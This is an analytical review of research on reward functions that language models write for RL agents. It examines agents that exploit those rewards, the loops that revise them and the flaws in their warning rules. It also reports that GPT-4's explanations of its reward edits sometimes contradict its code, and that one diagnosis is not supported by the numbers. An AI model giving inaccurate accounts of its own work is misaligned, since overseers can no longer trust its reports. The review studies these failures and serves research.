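GPT-4's explanations can also disagree with its code. For a task about catching an object, its explanation described making the reward more sensitive to rotation and leaving the distance term unchanged. But the code changed the reward from exp(−10d − 0.2θ) to exp(−12.5d − 0.1θ), where d is the distance to the target position and θ is the rotation error. This halved the sensitivity to rotation and raised the sensitivity to distance. Success still rose from 33% to 64%. Human code has similar mismatches. In the same paper, a comment in the human-written reward for a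 block-pushing task lists a penalty on the robot's actions as part of the total, but the code calculates that penalty and never uses it.

On this evidence, the exploits are much the same whether a person or a language model writes the reward code. Generated code differs more in how faults enter and recur, and a plausible explanation makes those faults easier to miss.

### Rates, labels and the choice of cases

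None of this shows how often generated rewards lead to exploits. For the key-and-door task, Wang and colleagues trained agents on ten one-shot functions. Average success was 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 percentage points. A spread that wide means most runs ended close to 0% or 100%, so several functions must have failed badly. Wang and colleagues identify repeating rewards and misread interfaces as the two recurring faults, but they call their audit descriptive. Failures caused by a misread interface may not involve any exploit.

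The papers use different names for similar events. Wang and colleagues call repeating rewards "reward flooding", Zeng and Xu write of sub-optimal behaviour, and Xie and colleagues write of ambiguity. A search for "reward hacking" would miss many of these events and find some false cases. When Wang and colleagues applied their warning rule to simulated runners, it flagged reward hacking in every round. Those tasks have no test of success, so the system recorded success as zero while the average reward was around 2,000. The warnings led the language model to remove useful terms from rewards that no agent had exploited.

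Authors also choose which failures to print, and in each of these papers the failure illustrates a problem that the proposed method is meant to fix. The papers use the circling agent to introduce a warning system, the arm that only touched the scissors to introduce a method for correcting weights, and the hopping humanoid and the upside-down Ant to introduce human feedback. Counting these cases would probably overstate how often revision removes exploits, because exploits that survived revision were less likely to be printed and those that nobody noticed could not be.

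A generated reward can also score well on a benchmark despite having a questionable design. Ma and colleagues print a reward for a robot hand that turns an object, as an example of a generated reward that conflicts with the human-written one and works better. Its distance term gives a fingertip the full value of 1 if it is more than 10 cm from the object's centre, but only 0.45 if it is 8 cm away. A separate penalty of 0.5 applies if any fingertip is beyond 10 cm. When the rotation part equals 1, a hand with all five fingertips at 8 cm gets 0.45, and a hand with all of them beyond 10 cm gets 0.50. Yet the trained policy's improvement over a sparse reward was 45% larger than the improvement from the human-written reward. The hand may have had to stay close to turn the object at all, or training may never have reached the alternative, and the benchmark score alone isn't enough to tell which.

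## Rewards that read variables only the simulator knows

The reward for the robot hand that turns an object reads the distance from each fingertip to the object's centre. The simulator can compute these distances exactly because it stores the position of everything in the scene, but a real robot would have to estimate them from cameras or touch sensors. Researchers call such quantities privileged variables.

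Rewards used in simulation normally read variables that only the simulator knows, as Lee, Subramanian and colleagues note in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The robot doesn't need these variables after training because it runs only the policy, not the reward. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to turn a cube in a robot hand. The reward read the cube's height and velocity, while the policy received the hand's 16 joint angles and their history but never the cube's position. The policy then turned a real cube without the height and velocity readings.

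The same applies to other uses of exact state during training. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), a language model wrote control programs that read exact object positions. Demonstrations from these programs raised the success rate of a small policy from 0% to 53%, and that policy can run on a real robot. Exact state becomes a problem again if training continues on the physical robot. For example, the experiments in *SLowRL* (2026) needed a motion-capture system to measure the true position and velocity of a four-legged robot's body.

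A reward that reads exact state is often harder to hack than one that reads camera images. From some angles, a gripper in front of a cube looks like a gripper holding it, but the distance stored in the simulator doesn't depend on the view. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best of 13 detectors based on vision-language models judged manipulation outcomes with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. An agent trained on such a judge would have many errors to exploit. Code also takes much less compute to run. Lee and colleagues trained on each candidate reward for 50 million steps in their tabletop tasks, and calling a vision-language model at every step would be impractical.

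A reward that uses exact variables can still be bad, though only some of the causes are exploits. The language model may misread a variable, the agent may be able to change a variable without making progress, the reward may copy the benchmark's success test, or the policy may depend on a flaw in the simulated physics.

### Misread and invented variables

Wang and colleagues found the misread action numbers in functions written from a basic prompt, which contained only the task and a short summary of the interface. Some functions written from this prompt also read fields that did not exist. The full prompt listed all seven actions, the three numbers that describe each visible square and every field the simulator is guaranteed to supply. The clean results with the full prompt came from 60 runs with three language models.

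The paper doesn't count the errors under the basic prompt, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The full prompt also stated that actions 0 and 1 are rotations, which addressed a mistake the researchers had already seen. With the full prompt, the same language model's one-shot success rose from 58.3% to 79.2% on the key-and-door task and from 31.2% to 52.1% on a related corridor task. But the full prompt also warned against weak or repeating rewards, so these gains can't all be credited to the interface description.

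An invented field can be hard to notice because the code may still run. One function in Wang and colleagues' paper looks up the simulator's description of the latest event with a command that returns an empty string if the field is missing. If a model used the same kind of command to read an invented field for "door open", the agent would never receive the bonus for opening the door, and no error message would appear. The agent would have less guidance, but it would have no extra reward to exploit.

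Reward code can also misread a real variable without causing an error. The reward for running in *DrEureka* takes the robot's forward speed from column 7 of a table of numbers. Column 8 holds the sideways speed, and code that read it by mistake would still run. For a task in which a four-legged robot balances on a ball, Ma and colleagues warned GPT-4 that the simulator's torque values were large and that any term using them should have a scale near 0.00001. The variable's name does not show that its values are large. The final reward did not use torque.

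Extra information can also lower success. Wang and colleagues removed the text descriptions of events, such as the opening of a door, from the prompt and the simulator's output, and ran the full revision process on five random seeds. Success on the key-and-door task fell only 2.2 points from 96.6%, while success on the corridor task rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. After reading the generated functions, they suggested that the event text had led the model to write overly specific rules.

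That explanation is plausible, but the result is only suggestive. The language model wrote new functions for each condition, and the success rate with event text had a standard deviation of 41 points across seeds. In the main experiment, which also included event text, the same process reached 86.7% over ten seeds. The 55.2% may therefore have been low by chance.

Most of these mistakes are ordinary bugs, but an agent could exploit some of them. Suppose a function is meant to give a reward of 0.02 for moving right but gives it for action 0 instead, which turns the agent left. The agent could then collect the reward by spinning on the spot.

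### Variables that change without progress

Even when a simulator reports contact between a gripper and a cube perfectly, an agent can touch the cube without lifting it. Zeng and Xu's grasping reward is vulnerable to this because it gives almost as much reward for contact as for a lift. An agent that only touched the cube would be exploiting the reward, even though the contact reading is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task as a standard example of reward hacking, but as an illustration, not a recorded case. The evidence that agents exploit contact readings in generated reward code still comes mainly from calculation.

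Velocity has a less obvious version of this weakness. For the cube-turning task, Ma and colleagues used a selection score that adds up the cube's rotation speed ω at every step, after limiting it to the range from −0.25 to 0.25 radians per second:

$$\text{score per step} = \text{clip}(\omega,\,-0.25,\,0.25)$$

Suppose the hand turns the cube forward at 0.25 radians per second for four seconds, then turns it back at 5 radians per second for 0.2 seconds. The cube ends where it started, but the forward turn adds 0.25 × 4 = 1.00 to the score and the return subtracts only 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Rocking the cube this way gives the hand about 90% of the highest possible score for those 4.2 seconds.

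The human-written reward for this task contains the same limited term, although its penalties for effort and for moving the fingers would make rocking less rewarding. GPT-4's reward has no lower limit, so the fast return subtracts the full 5 × 0.2 = 1.00 and cancels the gain from the forward turn. On this point the generated reward is safer than both the human-written reward and the score used to select it.

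The limit was meant to reduce the effect of false readings. According to the paper, the simulator sometimes produced extreme values for the cube's rotation speed, so the prompt asked for a speed of about 0.25. GPT-4's code still gives more reward for faster rotation, up to 1.25 per step, so a false spike could produce five times the reward for turning at the requested speed. A limit on both sides protects against false spikes but rewards rocking. Removing the lower limit stops rocking from being rewarded but weakens that protection. A reward based on the change in the cube's total angle since the start of the episode would avoid rocking but still need a check for false readings.

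The paper reports no policy that used either loophole. On the real hand, the best policy trained with GPT-4's reward turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed setup. The average across 16 policies was 4.67.

### Rewards that copy the success test

Benchmarks usually decide success by reading the simulator's state, and generated reward code can often read the same variables. In the arm-reaching tasks that Wang and colleagues used, the interface supplies the distance from the arm's tip to the target, and success means a distance below 0.05. A reward based on that distance is sensible because it measures exactly what the benchmark checks, but its agreement with the success rate is little evidence that either one captures the instruction. Using the same variable for both also inflates the correlation between reward and success.

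*DrEureka* has a closer match. The robot had to run at 2 metres per second, and the selection score at each step, where v is its forward speed, was

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(v-2)^2}{0.25}\right)$$

In one version of the experiment, the main term of GPT-4's reward was the same expression as the score, but with a divisor of 2 instead of 0.25. Both are highest at exactly 2 metres per second and ignore how the robot moves. The human-written reward uses the score's exact expression for its speed term, so this kind of copying did not begin with language models.

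A reward that copies a success test also copies the test's mistakes. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot episodes. In about a quarter of them, the success test included a condition that the instruction did not mention or contradicted the instruction. The programs in that analysis controlled robots directly and were not used as training rewards, but a reward built on such a test would train a robot to meet the same unstated requirement.

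Copying is a weakness in the evaluation rather than an exploit, but it can hide an exploit, because an agent that satisfies a faulty test gets high reward and counts as a success. Checking the behaviour then requires something outside the shared variables, such as a person watching a video or a trial on a real robot.

### A comparison on a real robot

Ma and colleagues ran such a trial in 2024 with a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. GPT-4 wrote and revised rewards for the running task in Eureka's search loop, working from one of two prompts. The plain prompt asked only for a forward speed of exactly 2 metres per second. The prompt with safety instructions added that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady. It also asked for a torso height near 0.34 metres, an upright posture, smooth leg movements and joints kept away from their limits.

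For this comparison, the researchers did not vary the simulated physics during training. They tested the resulting policies in simulation and on a 5-metre track in the lab.

| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instructions | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| Plain | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The plain prompt produced the faster robot in simulation, but that robot ran with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. On the real track, it fell on its face at the starting line. At the average speeds in the table, the selection score is still higher for the dragging robot, at about 0.89, than for the one that could run in the lab, at about 0.70.

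The printed rewards help explain the difference. The plain reward combines a speed term with penalties for sudden changes in action and for rotation of the body. It has no term for height, and dragging the hip may have reduced the rotation penalty by steadying the body. The other reward multiplies five terms, for speed, height, posture, joint limits and smoothness, so a low value in any of them reduces the total. A torso 10 cm too low would cut the total by 39%. With everything else perfect, a robot running that low at 1.83 metres per second would get 0.51 per step, while an upright robot running at 1.70 would get 0.74.

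The four terms other than speed match the details in the safety instructions almost one for one. A person had already worked out how the robot should run and put it in the prompt. The comparison is therefore better evidence that complete instructions help than that a general request to be safe does. It also covers only the final reward from each prompt, and another search with the plain prompt might have found a better reward.

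### Flaws in the simulated physics

The paper describes the dragging gait as exploiting the simulation, but doesn't identify which part of the simulated physics was wrong. Simulated friction may have let the hip slide more easily than the lab floor did, or the motors may have responded differently. The gait was also unnatural in simulation, so a missing requirement in the reward contributed to the problem regardless of the flaw in the physics.

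A failure on the real robot doesn't by itself show that the reward was at fault. Ma and colleagues also trained policies using the reward from the safety instructions while randomly varying friction, mass and other physical properties, a method called domain randomisation. When GPT-4 chose the ranges from limits that a trained policy could handle, the average real speed rose to 1.66 metres per second. When it chose them without those limits, with the same reward, 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous, and the average speed was 0.09 metres per second. The researchers did not train policies using the plain reward with domain randomisation, so it's unclear whether varied physics alone would have prevented the dragging gait.

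Not every flaw in the simulated physics causes a failure; a flaw matters when the policy comes to depend on it. In the balancing task, the simulator treated the ball as rigid, but the real one was soft and bouncy. The robot still stayed on the real ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the lab, longer than the 10.7 seconds in the more heavily disturbed simulation.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows how this can happen when a neural network replaces the usual physics calculations. The networks had learned from 10,000 rows of recorded walking that included no falls. During policy training, they predicted falls in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes when the researchers tested them with the usual physics calculations. Training had led the policies into situations far from the recordings, where the networks' predictions were wrong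 in the policies' favour. That work concerns simulators, not generated rewards, and an ordinary physics engine is unlikely to miss falls so completely. But it separates the two causes better than *DrEureka* does, because it compares the same policies under different dynamics. Running a policy in a second physics engine, as the experimenters did in *SLowRL* for another purpose, would be an easy first check before a trial on a robot.

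Whether such behaviour is a reward exploit depends on the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* classifies simulator bugs separately from reward hacking. If the task was to run at 2 metres per second in simulation, the dragging robot came close to that speed, so its gait was successful but unsafe. If the task was to make the real robot run, the behaviour fits the definition of an exploit, because the policy earned high reward in training without learning the task. The researchers intended the second task, but the plain prompt did not mention a real robot, so the fault began with the prompt.

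Later descriptions can make the comparison sound more general than it was. Lee and colleagues summarise it as showing that safety-aware prompting reduces the scope for reward hacking, but it tested only one final reward per prompt on one robot. A firmer test would run several independent searches for each prompt and train policies with every resulting reward, both with and without domain randomisation.

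*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) approaches the missing requirements differently, by having two newer language models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6, propose rules for how a four-legged robot should move over time. The method then uses recordings of expert movement to set the numbers in the rules and remove rules that the experts systematically break. This could supply details such as torso height without a person listing them in a prompt. The researchers have tested the method only in simulation, so it is still unknown whether rewards built this way produce gaits that work on a real robot.

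## Experiments that revise the reward and measure task success

A revised reward may work better than the one before it because the revision fixed a fault, or just because the language model had better luck on its second try. A single example can't show which. Wang and colleagues made the comparison many times on 13 simulated tasks, then ran controls that cast doubt on part of what their main results seem to show.

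### One run, from first draft to final agent

Nine of the tasks are MiniGrid puzzles, including the key-and-door task (DoorKey-8×8) and the corridor task (KeyCorridor). The other four run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In two of these, an arm must reach a target, and in the other two, a simulated body must move forward. All the agents learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, writes the rewards.

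On a grid task, Haiku can revise its reward function up to three times, each time after a 500-episode trial. Revision stops early if the agent succeeds in at least 95% of a trial's episodes. A new agent then trains on the latest version for 3,000 episodes. The result is its success rate over the last 100 episodes.

Most conditions have ten runs, each with its own random seed and its own reward function.

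This loop always continues with the newest version of the reward function, even if an older one did better in its trial, whereas Eureka chooses among candidates. A function from the third revision goes into full training without a trial. Whether an exploit persists, changes or disappears therefore depends on how Haiku rewrites the code, not on selection among candidates.

### What sets off the warning

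The reward-hacking warning, triggered by an average reward above 0.5 and success below 20%, can also appear when an agent is learning well. The printed function that ended at 99% success on DoorKey-8×8 pays 0.2 once for picking up the key and 0.3 once for opening the door. If an agent has learned to do both every time but reaches the goal in only 10% of episodes, it averages 0.5 from the two bonuses and about 0.09 from the goal. The total of about 0.59 triggers the warning, although nothing is wrong with the reward and the agent just needs more training.

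The prompt makes this more likely because it recommends a bonus of 0.1 to 0.3 for each intermediate step, and two or three such bonuses are enough to reach the threshold.

An agent that collects 0.4 per episode and never finishes triggers neither this warning nor the one for weak rewards, which requires both figures to be below 0.1. A third rule is meant to detect when learning has levelled off, but it requires more than 1,000 trial episodes and these trials had only 500. Because the rule had no effect here, it later serves as an accidental check on how noisy the experiments are.

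Wang and colleagues classified 49 revised reward functions by what was wrong with them. They labelled 23 as repeating rewards and 17 as misreadings of actions or variables. The other nine were rare or mixed cases, only one of which was clearly a reward too weak to help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the same functions independently and agreed on all 17 misreadings but only 15 of the 23 repeating rewards. It labelled the other eight as rare or mixed cases.

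Nearly half of these functions had the fault that lets an agent earn reward by circling. This doesn't measure the rate at which Haiku writes exploitable rewards, because the sample excludes functions that worked at the first trial and so were never revised. The labels also describe the code rather than what agents did, so a labeled function may contain a repeating reward that no agent ever learned to collect.

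### Large gains on two tasks, little elsewhere

The table gives average success rates in percent. Success rates on two other grid tasks stayed below 1% with every reward, and the two locomotion tasks have no success test.

| Task | No added reward | One-shot | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
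| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Reacher | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| FetchReach | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 |

The main evidence for revision comes from DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where the gains over one-shot generation remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The KeyCorridor average includes one run that reached only 19% and another that reached 50%, which means that the other eight averaged almost exactly 100%.

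In DoorKey-5×5, the small version of the key-and-door task, agents with no added reward succeed almost every time. One-shot rewards lowered the average success rate to 85.3%, so the rewards themselves caused the drop, probably because one or two of the ten reward functions were bad. Revising the rewards brought the average back to 99.7%.

Results were worse on LavaGap, where the agent has to get past a strip of lava, and on FourRooms. One-shot rewards lowered success on both tasks, and revision recovered only part of the loss. Adding no reward worked best on both, but the loop cannot choose that option because it can only write another reward function.

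### Bad code or too little training

The revised condition uses up to 4,500 episodes, including the trials, while one-shot training uses 3,000. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained one-shot agents for 4,500 episodes. Success on DoorKey-8×8 barely changed, going from 58.3% to 57.9%. On KeyCorridor it rose from 31.2% to 54.8%, which closes over 40% of the gap to the revised rewards.

The two results seem to differ because the reward on DoorKey-8×8 had the wrong optimum, whereas learning on KeyCorridor had stalled. If circling earns more than finishing, another 1,500 episodes of training won't help, and they didn't on DoorKey-8×8. At least some of the KeyCorridor agents seem to have been learning the right behavior but needed more training.

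On DoorKey-8×8, the scores of ten agents trained on one reward function had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With ten different functions and the same seed, the standard deviation was 47.5 points. Across every combination of five functions and five seeds, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation, so a short trial on this task will usually expose a bad function. On KeyCorridor the same estimate was 50%, with an uncertainty range from 0 to 90%, so a poor trial there is much weaker evidence of a fault in the code.

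### How much the list of known failures did

During revision, Haiku also gets a short list of mistakes to avoid: adding bonuses at every step, confusing action numbers with directions, and making bonuses too small. The one-shot prompt in the main experiment didn't include this list. It did include an instruction to use one-time bonuses, but Haiku still wrote a reward of 0.01 for every step spent holding the key.

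Two controls separate the effect of the fixed list from that of the other feedback. In the first, Haiku received only the success rate, the average reward, a note that the results were suboptimal, and a request for a better function. In the second, it also received the fixed list, but no warnings about what had gone wrong in its own trial.

| Information given for revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
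|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Numbers and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers, fixed list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Revising the reward from numbers alone did little. On KeyCorridor, it ended below the 31.2% that Haiku reached with no revision, although the results varied enough that the drop could be due to chance. A low success rate indicates a problem but not its cause. If the model treats the problem as a lack of guidance, it may add the same kind of repeating reward that caused it.

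The fixed list recovered about two-thirds of the difference on DoorKey-8×8 and almost four-fifths on KeyCorridor. The remaining gaps, 10 and 16 points, are too small to distinguish from chance with ten runs each. One seed accounts for almost all of the gap on DoorKey-8×8. It ended at 1% with the list alone and at 100% with warnings, which shifts the ten-run average by 9.9 points. Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that warnings can rescue a hard case, but Haiku may also have written something better in that run by chance.

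The list matters more than the warnings for judging whether automation removes exploits. People wrote the list, and its first two entries describe the two faults they found most often in the generated code, so the automated part of the system mostly applied a diagnosis that people had already made. This is useful because the same few faults keep recurring, but it is weak evidence that the loop would find and fix a kind of exploit missing from the list.

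The printed example on DoorKey-8×8 shows that the repair can be simple. The main change from the first draft is that the final function no longer rewards the agent for holding the key. Its reward consists of the original task reward, the two one-time bonuses and a penalty for standing still for more than 60 steps. The paper credits the function with tracking the agent's progress across the rooms, but the code only records that progress and doesn't reward it.

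### Revising one reward or drawing three

Another, much cruder way to deal with bad reward code is to have the model write three functions independently, try each for 500 episodes, and run the full training with the best one. This uses the same number of episodes as three rounds of revision, and nobody has to work out what was wrong with the other two.

It reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8, against 97.6% for revision, and 60.1% on KeyCorridor, against 86.7%. Both methods reached 24.3% on UnlockPickup. None of the differences is statistically significant, though the KeyCorridor gap is large enough that it may well be real.

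Simple probability predicts most of this. Suppose each function either works or fails completely, and a short trial can tell which. If a fraction p of functions work, the chance that at least one of three works is

$$1-(1-p)^3$$

On DoorKey-8×8, p is about 0.583, which gives a predicted 93%, almost exactly the observed figure. On KeyCorridor, p is about 0.312, which gives a predicted 67%, but the observed figure was 60.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this shortfall arises because independent drafts often share the same flaws, but it is small and could equally come from trials that picked the wrong function.

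Three independent draws with a better first prompt might do everything that revision did on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor. With the full prompt, Haiku's one-shot success rate was 79.2% on DoorKey-8×8 and 52.1% on KeyCorridor. By the same formula, at least one of three draws would be expected to succeed about 99% and 89% of the time, slightly above the revised results in the main experiment. The KeyCorridor figure is rough because some rewards there only partly work.

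The researchers also tested a small population search, which used four calls to Haiku and the same 4,500 episodes. It had higher average success than their own revision method on both DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor.

Writing new drafts from scratch works when good reward functions are common. If only one in a hundred drafts is good, three drafts will almost never include one, and it makes more sense to revise the best of them. That may be why Ma and colleagues got a different result with Eureka. They compared 32 first drafts with two rounds of 16 candidates, where the second round revised the best of the first. Two rounds did better on both of their groups of tasks. Those tasks included difficult manipulation with two robot hands, and GPT-4 saw the training record of every reward term, far more information than the two numbers Haiku saw.

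Later comparisons of search methods often control the budget, but they don't settle whether revising rewards works better than sampling the same number of fresh ones. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) gives every method the same number of reward samples, 72 for locomotion and 128 for its other tasks. But all five rival methods build new rewards from earlier ones, so the results don't show what 128 fresh drafts would achieve. *MLREF* (2026), a method that reuses parts of earlier rewards, runs three complete searches for each task and keeps the best result. Its final scores therefore combine the benefit of revising within a search with the benefit of choosing among three. It does train five new policies on the chosen reward, which guards against crediting the reward for one lucky training run.

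### The same prompt with three models

In the cleanest test of revision, by Wang and colleagues, the one-shot and revision prompts contained the same full interface description and the same checks for known failures. The revision prompt added only the model's previous code, the trial results and any warnings. They ran the test with Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, using ten seeds each time.

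That gives six comparisons between one-shot generation and revision. If they are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 26%, so the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. None of the six differences remained significant. The effect size also varied with the model and the task.

The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from revision. Haiku's informed one-shot rewards already succeeded 79.2% of the time on DoorKey-8×8, so revision could add at most 20.8 points. If those one-shot runs mostly ended near 0% or 100%, their standard deviation would be about 43 points, and the average of ten runs would have a standard error of roughly 13 points. A 100% success rate after revision would then not be statistically significant in an ordinary comparison of the two groups, even before any correction.

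A good part of both the 39-point gain on DoorKey-8×8 and the 55-point gain on KeyCorridor came from telling the model things it could have been told at the start, rather than from learning from trial results.

### When the warning is wrong

The warning can also make the reward worse, because a model that reads "reward hacking" will look for something to remove. Wang and colleagues tested this by switching off one rule at a time and running each version with three seeds.

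| Task | All rules | No reward-hacking rule | No weak-reward rule | No levelling-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 93% | 95% | 64% | 97% |
| KeyCorridor | 71% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| UnlockPickup | 21% | 25% | 23% | 23% |

Removing the reward-hacking rule raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100% and didn't lower it on any of the other three tasks. The researchers conclude that the rule was raising false alarms and prompting revisions that damaged good rewards. This is plausible because two ordinary bonuses can easily trigger the rule. KeyCorridor has three intermediate steps, so a half-trained agent could collect enough reward to trigger it well before learning to finish the task.

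Chance alone can produce large differences in the last column. The levelling-off rule couldn't operate in a 500-episode trial, so removing it could not have affected the results, yet KeyCorridor success was 71% with the rule and 18% without it. That 53-point drop is larger than the 29-point gain from removing the reward-hacking rule, so the gain may also be due to chance.

Changing the rule's threshold gave the opposite result on KeyCorridor. Raising the reward needed for a warning from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 1.0 should produce fewer false alarms. If fewer warnings helped on this task, average success should have risen, but it fell from 74% to 53% and then 48%. On DoorKey-8×8, average success rose from 80% to 94% and then 99%. These averages each come from at most five runs, and the paper treats them as a guide to calibration.

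KeyCorridor is a noisy task. Four smaller sets of runs with the default settings, 16 runs in all, averaged roughly 55% success, and no set got above 71%. The 86.7% from the main experiment therefore looks lucky, although even 55% is far above the 11.5% from revision with numbers alone.

The false alarms in locomotion are firmer evidence because the rule itself explains them. Success is always recorded as zero, so any large reward triggers a warning. It is less clear how much the agents' performance suffered when Haiku then removed useful terms. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had an average return of 2,040 with the faulty warnings and 2,190 with one-shot rewards, but separate runs differed by several hundred points. Hopper, which has one leg, did slightly better with the faulty warnings (525) than with one-shot rewards (485).

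The researchers then replaced the success-based rules with rules based on the trend in the return. The new rules trigger a warning if the average in the second half of the trial is less than 90% of the average in the first half, or if the two differ by less than 5%. After that, no run received the false warning. HalfCheetah ended at 2,215, almost the same as with one-shot rewards, and Hopper ended at 472. A Hopper agent trained on the ordinary reward for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 reached 882, far above every version with a generated reward, so Hopper mostly needed more training rather than a revised reward.

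Longer trials and a milder warning might reduce false alarms on the grid tasks. A longer trial gives a slow learner time to pass 20% success. With 800 episodes in each trial, all three KeyCorridor runs reached 100%, though three runs on this task are weak evidence. The current warning reads "REWARD HACKING DETECTED", and Wang and colleagues suspect that it pushes the model to overcorrect. The numbers would better support a message saying that reward is high while success is low, and that the agent may be exploiting the reward or may still be learning.

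### Exploits that pass the test

These experiments give fair evidence that revision can find and often repair an exploit that lowers the success rate, at least on small grid tasks when the prompt lists known faults. The evidence covers only such exploits, because the reward-hacking warning appears only when success is below 20%, and revision stops when success reaches 95%.

This loop can miss reward hacking that passes the success test. If the test had been to come near 2 metres per second in simulation, the robot that dragged its hip along the ground could have passed on its first trial, and the loop would have sent the robot's reward to full training unchanged. Allowing more rounds wouldn't have helped, because the loop would have ended after the first.

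In MiniGrid, an agent that passes the success test has almost certainly done what the designer wanted, because reaching the goal square is the task and the puzzles are built so that the agent has to get the key and open the door on the way. This makes success a trustworthy measure in these experiments, but it also means they could hardly have contained an exploit that passes the test. Finding none there is not evidence that such exploits are absent from tasks such as running or grasping, where a test covers only part of what people care about.

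Even on a grid, the result depends on counting success correctly. An earlier version of the paper reported 88.8% success for revised rewards on LavaGap, ahead of every alternative. After the researchers corrected how they counted success, that figure fell to 54.4%. One-shot rewards fell from 64.3% to 38.2%, while agents with no added reward stayed at 64.4%. The old method may sometimes have counted added reward as success, since only the figure for agents without it stayed the same. LavaGap had been among the method's best results, but after the correction, revising the reward did worse than adding no reward.

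## Checking whether a reward ranks success above failure

When a new agent is trained on every version of the reward code, much of the time goes to finding out that a revision was bad. A faster check needs no new training because it reuses episodes from earlier agents. It computes the reward the new code would have given each episode and tests whether completed episodes get more than failed ones. If a failed episode gets more than a completed one, the code ranks at least one pair in the wrong order.

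### The test inside a revision loop

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, built this check into a system called CARD. GPT-4 writes one reward function and an agent trains on it. The system sends GPT-4 the training figures for each reward term, along with step-by-step records of the episodes with the highest and lowest returns, and GPT-4 rewrites the function. Each rewrite then has to pass the ranking test before any agent trains on it. In its strict form, the test requires

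$$\min_{\text{completed}} \frac{G}{T} \;>\; \max_{\text{failed}} \frac{G}{T}$$

where G is an episode's total reward and T is its number of steps. Even the worst success has to beat the best failure. In practice the system accepts a function if successes outscore failures in more than 80% of comparisons. An agent then trains on it, and its episodes join the record. If the function fails, GPT-4 gets an example of a success and a failure in the wrong order and tries again.

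CARD matched or beat expert-written rewards on 10 of 12 simulated manipulation tasks after two rounds of revision. It used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. A third round improved results on two of the harder tasks but made them considerably worse on two others. Sun and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 made unwanted changes to reward functions that were already good.

### Lifting a cube

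The paper gives the full history of one task, in which an arm must lift a cube 20 cm. The weights changed as follows.

| Version | Distance to cube | Size of action | Height of cube | Holding the cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1.0, only at full height | 0.5 |
| First revision | −2.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 per metre | 0.5 |
| Second revision | −1.0 | −0.05 | 10.0 per metre | 0.5 |
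| Third revision | −0.5 | −0.02 | 5.0 per metre | 0.2 |

The agent trained on the first draft never lifted the cube to the target height, but it collected an average holding reward of 77 out of a possible 100 per episode. It therefore held the cube about three-quarters of the time. The arithmetic on Zeng and Xu's grasping reward showed a risk of this behaviour, and this is a recorded case of it.

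The cause depends on whether success ended the training episodes. If it did, finishing gave a single reward of 1.0 and gave up future holding rewards worth about 2.8 at the task's discount factor of 0.85, so the reward had the wrong optimum. If episodes continued, a lifted cube gave a reward of 1.5 per step, compared with 0.5 for one on the floor. In that case, learning had stalled because raising the cube added no reward until it reached the full height.

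GPT-4's first revision rewarded every centimetre of height, which is a sensible repair for either problem, but both it and the second revision failed the ranking test. Under the second revision, a successful episode scored −85.0 over 104 steps (about −0.82 per step), while a failed one scored −15.4 over 200 steps (about −0.08 per step). GPT-4's explanation was that the holding reward let failed episodes build up a good score, so it cut that reward from 0.5 to 0.2.

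The printed totals don't support that diagnosis. The same successful episode scored −170.08 under the first revision and exactly half that, −85.04, under the second. The second revision halved both penalties, left the holding reward unchanged and raised the reward for height, so the total could halve exactly only if this "success" had earned nothing for holding or lifting. The failed episode went from −33.4 to −15.4, which means it earned at most about 2.6 for holding and lifting over all 200 steps. Without that reward it would still have averaged −0.09 per step, far above the success. The penalties for distance account for nearly all of the gap between the two episodes.

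Under this code, a successful lift should earn something for height, not zero, and the penalties imply that the gripper averaged 70 to 80 cm from the cube. The re-scoring may have used the wrong positions. The reward function takes only the action as input and reads positions from the live simulator, so scoring an old episode means restoring the simulator to each recorded state, which the system may not have done correctly.

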